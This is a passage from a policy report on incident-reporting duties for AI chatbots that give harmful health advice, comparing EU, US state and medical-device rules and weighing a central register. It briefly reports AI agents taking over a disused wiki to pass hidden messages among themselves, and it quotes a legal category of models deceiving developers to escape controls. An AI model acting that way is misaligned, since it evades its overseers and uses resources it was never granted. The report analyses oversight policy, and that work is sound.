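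But the code also lists public health as a type of risk, and it lists a model's number of users and its tendency to hallucinate as sources of risk. A fault that gives 1,200 people a week dangerous advice is easier to call systemic than one bad answer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a developer that isn't sure loses little by reporting.

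The best-known reports so far concern incidents unrelated to health advice. In one, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had found the agents. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell how much delay it will accept. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

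### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

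New York's deadline also starts earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company there must report when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. The New York law creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

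None of this helps the woman. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

- Someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, and a person is injured or killed.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person is injured or killed.
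- The model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

When an assistant answers a question wrongly, nobody has stolen it, and it hasn't escaped or deceived its developer. The second category wouldn't apply either, even if the same bad advice gave 60 people liver failure. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it also requires the harm to come from a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

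Arnold and Llerena argue that these conditions defeat the purpose of reporting. A developer often can't tell whether an incident shows increased risk until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to start that investigation. For the same reason, drug regulators accept reports of suspected reactions without proof that the drug caused them.

California's SB 243, also in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some general assistants may fit that description. Operators of these chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide or self-harm. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on those procedures and how often they referred users to crisis services. The report doesn't describe individual injuries, and it wouldn't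 include an overdose that followed a calm question about cold remedies.

### The paracetamol case under each law

The table shows how each law applies to the woman's hospital stay. The second product is a chatbot that its maker advertises as a safe way to check which medicines to take.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | General assistant | Chatbot sold for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | In force | No report | If the FDA enforces its rules for this product: FDA, 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
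| EU device regulation | In force; revision pending | No report | National device authority, 10 days if the harm was unanticipated, otherwise 15; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
| British device rules | Current deadlines since June 2025 | No report | MHRA, same deadlines as the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No report | No report of the injury, even after those dates |
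| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Unclear; if so, the model's developer tells the AI Office, within 15 days under the code | Unclear, as for a general assistant, if it uses one of the largest models |
| California SB 53 | In force | No report | No report |
| California SB 243 | In force; annual reports from July 2027 | No report of the injury | No report of the injury |
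| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No report | No report |

Because 1,200 people a week receive the same answer, the danger isn't limited to one patient, and the maker of the medical chatbot should consider the shortest reporting deadlines. It would probably also have to report the fix, while the operator of the general assistant could make the same fix without telling anyone.

The hospital can still report the overdose to a medicines regulator, but as a case about paracetamol rather than the assistant.

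### Voluntary channels

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has collected reports of harm from AI since 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group news articles and other accounts of the same event. It includes an entry on Tessa. The database is good for preserving public cases for researchers, but its editors can't demand an operator's logs. It also relies heavily on the press, so it misses the same unpublicised cases that the lawsuits and news stories miss.

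The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. One entry, *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation*, shows a weakness of this method. It is based on articles about two published studies, and the software classed it as an incident of injury because millions of people use chatbots that give such advice. The entry identifies no patient, assistant or date, and a drug company with so little information would not have a valid case report.

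In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a form with 29 items. Using the form is voluntary, but anyone who does must complete seven of the items. It separates incidents, where AI leads to harm, from hazards, where it could. The Commission wants its own reports to match the framework as far as possible. A shared form would let regulators in several countries combine their cases.

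The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, went further and recommended a government system for reporting adverse events. Developers would have to report, and users could choose to. The system would start with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms. SB 53 adopted part of this idea. Members of the public can report to the Office of Emergency Services, but only about critical safety incidents.

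Patients and doctors in Britain already know the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a suspected side effect of a medicine or a problem with a medical device, including software. Extending it to general assistants would mostly mean accepting reports about products that aren't legally devices. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that recognising "AI psychosis", delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, could help regulators such as the MHRA log these harms as they do side effects.

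They also warn against creating a new diagnosis from anecdotes when nobody has shown that chatbots cause the illness. A Yellow Card report records a suspicion, so it doesn't require a new diagnosis.

### Would a central register help?

The main argument for a register is that each operator sees too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose 20 companies offer assistants built on the same model, and a fault puts one user of each assistant in hospital every month. If people report only 5% of these cases, each company hears of one about every 20 months and may dismiss it as bad luck. A register would receive about one report a month, all describing the same mistake.

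It would also give clinicians such as Scott Winters's therapists somewhere to report such advice. A busy therapist is more likely to fill in one familiar form than to find the right contact at each AI company.

The register could handle reports of serious harm, but a looser threshold could swamp it with trivial ones. If one in a million of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT a health question each day led to a report of serious harm, the register would get about 14,600 reports a year from ChatGPT, compared with the more than two million device reports the FDA receives. Au Yeung and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Reporting each of them every week would produce about 29 million reports a year, most of which would not show whether ChatGPT had done any harm. Drug regulators cope by prioritizing serious cases and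 using statistics to screen the rest.

Many reports would be poor, leaving out the exact answer or even the assistant's name. The drug system's four minimum facts are a good starting point, with the assistant's name in place of the medicine's. The register should also ask for the approximate date, since the assistant may have changed, and then ask the operator for the conversation. The data would still be noisy, because news coverage would probably prompt extra reports, as it does for drugs.

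Privacy is harder to protect here than in reports about drugs, because a chat may contain details about the user's job, family and illness that identify them even without a name. The register could hold a short summary and the harmful passage, while the operator stores the full conversation securely for investigators. The people running the register would then have to trust the operator not to lose the conversation.

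Companies may fear that a report will be used against them in court. Under the US device rule, a report is not an admission, but the rule doesn't stop a lawyer from using the facts in it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. This makes sense for minor faults, but for a critical one, the regulator needs to know which assistant is dangerous to warn the people using it.

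Purely voluntary reporting would fail in a different way, because the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to take part. Even when reporting is compulsory, some incidents go unreported, as the burns from the warming blanket did.

A register also needs people who can act on the reports, since faster reporting of drug reactions hasn't led to faster withdrawals. Arnold and Llerena argue similarly that, under the US state laws, a report sent to an agency with little authority costs money and changes almost nothing. If the register received one report of a paracetamol overdose each month but had no clinician to compare them and no power to demand the logs, the 20 companies would keep treating their cases as bad luck.
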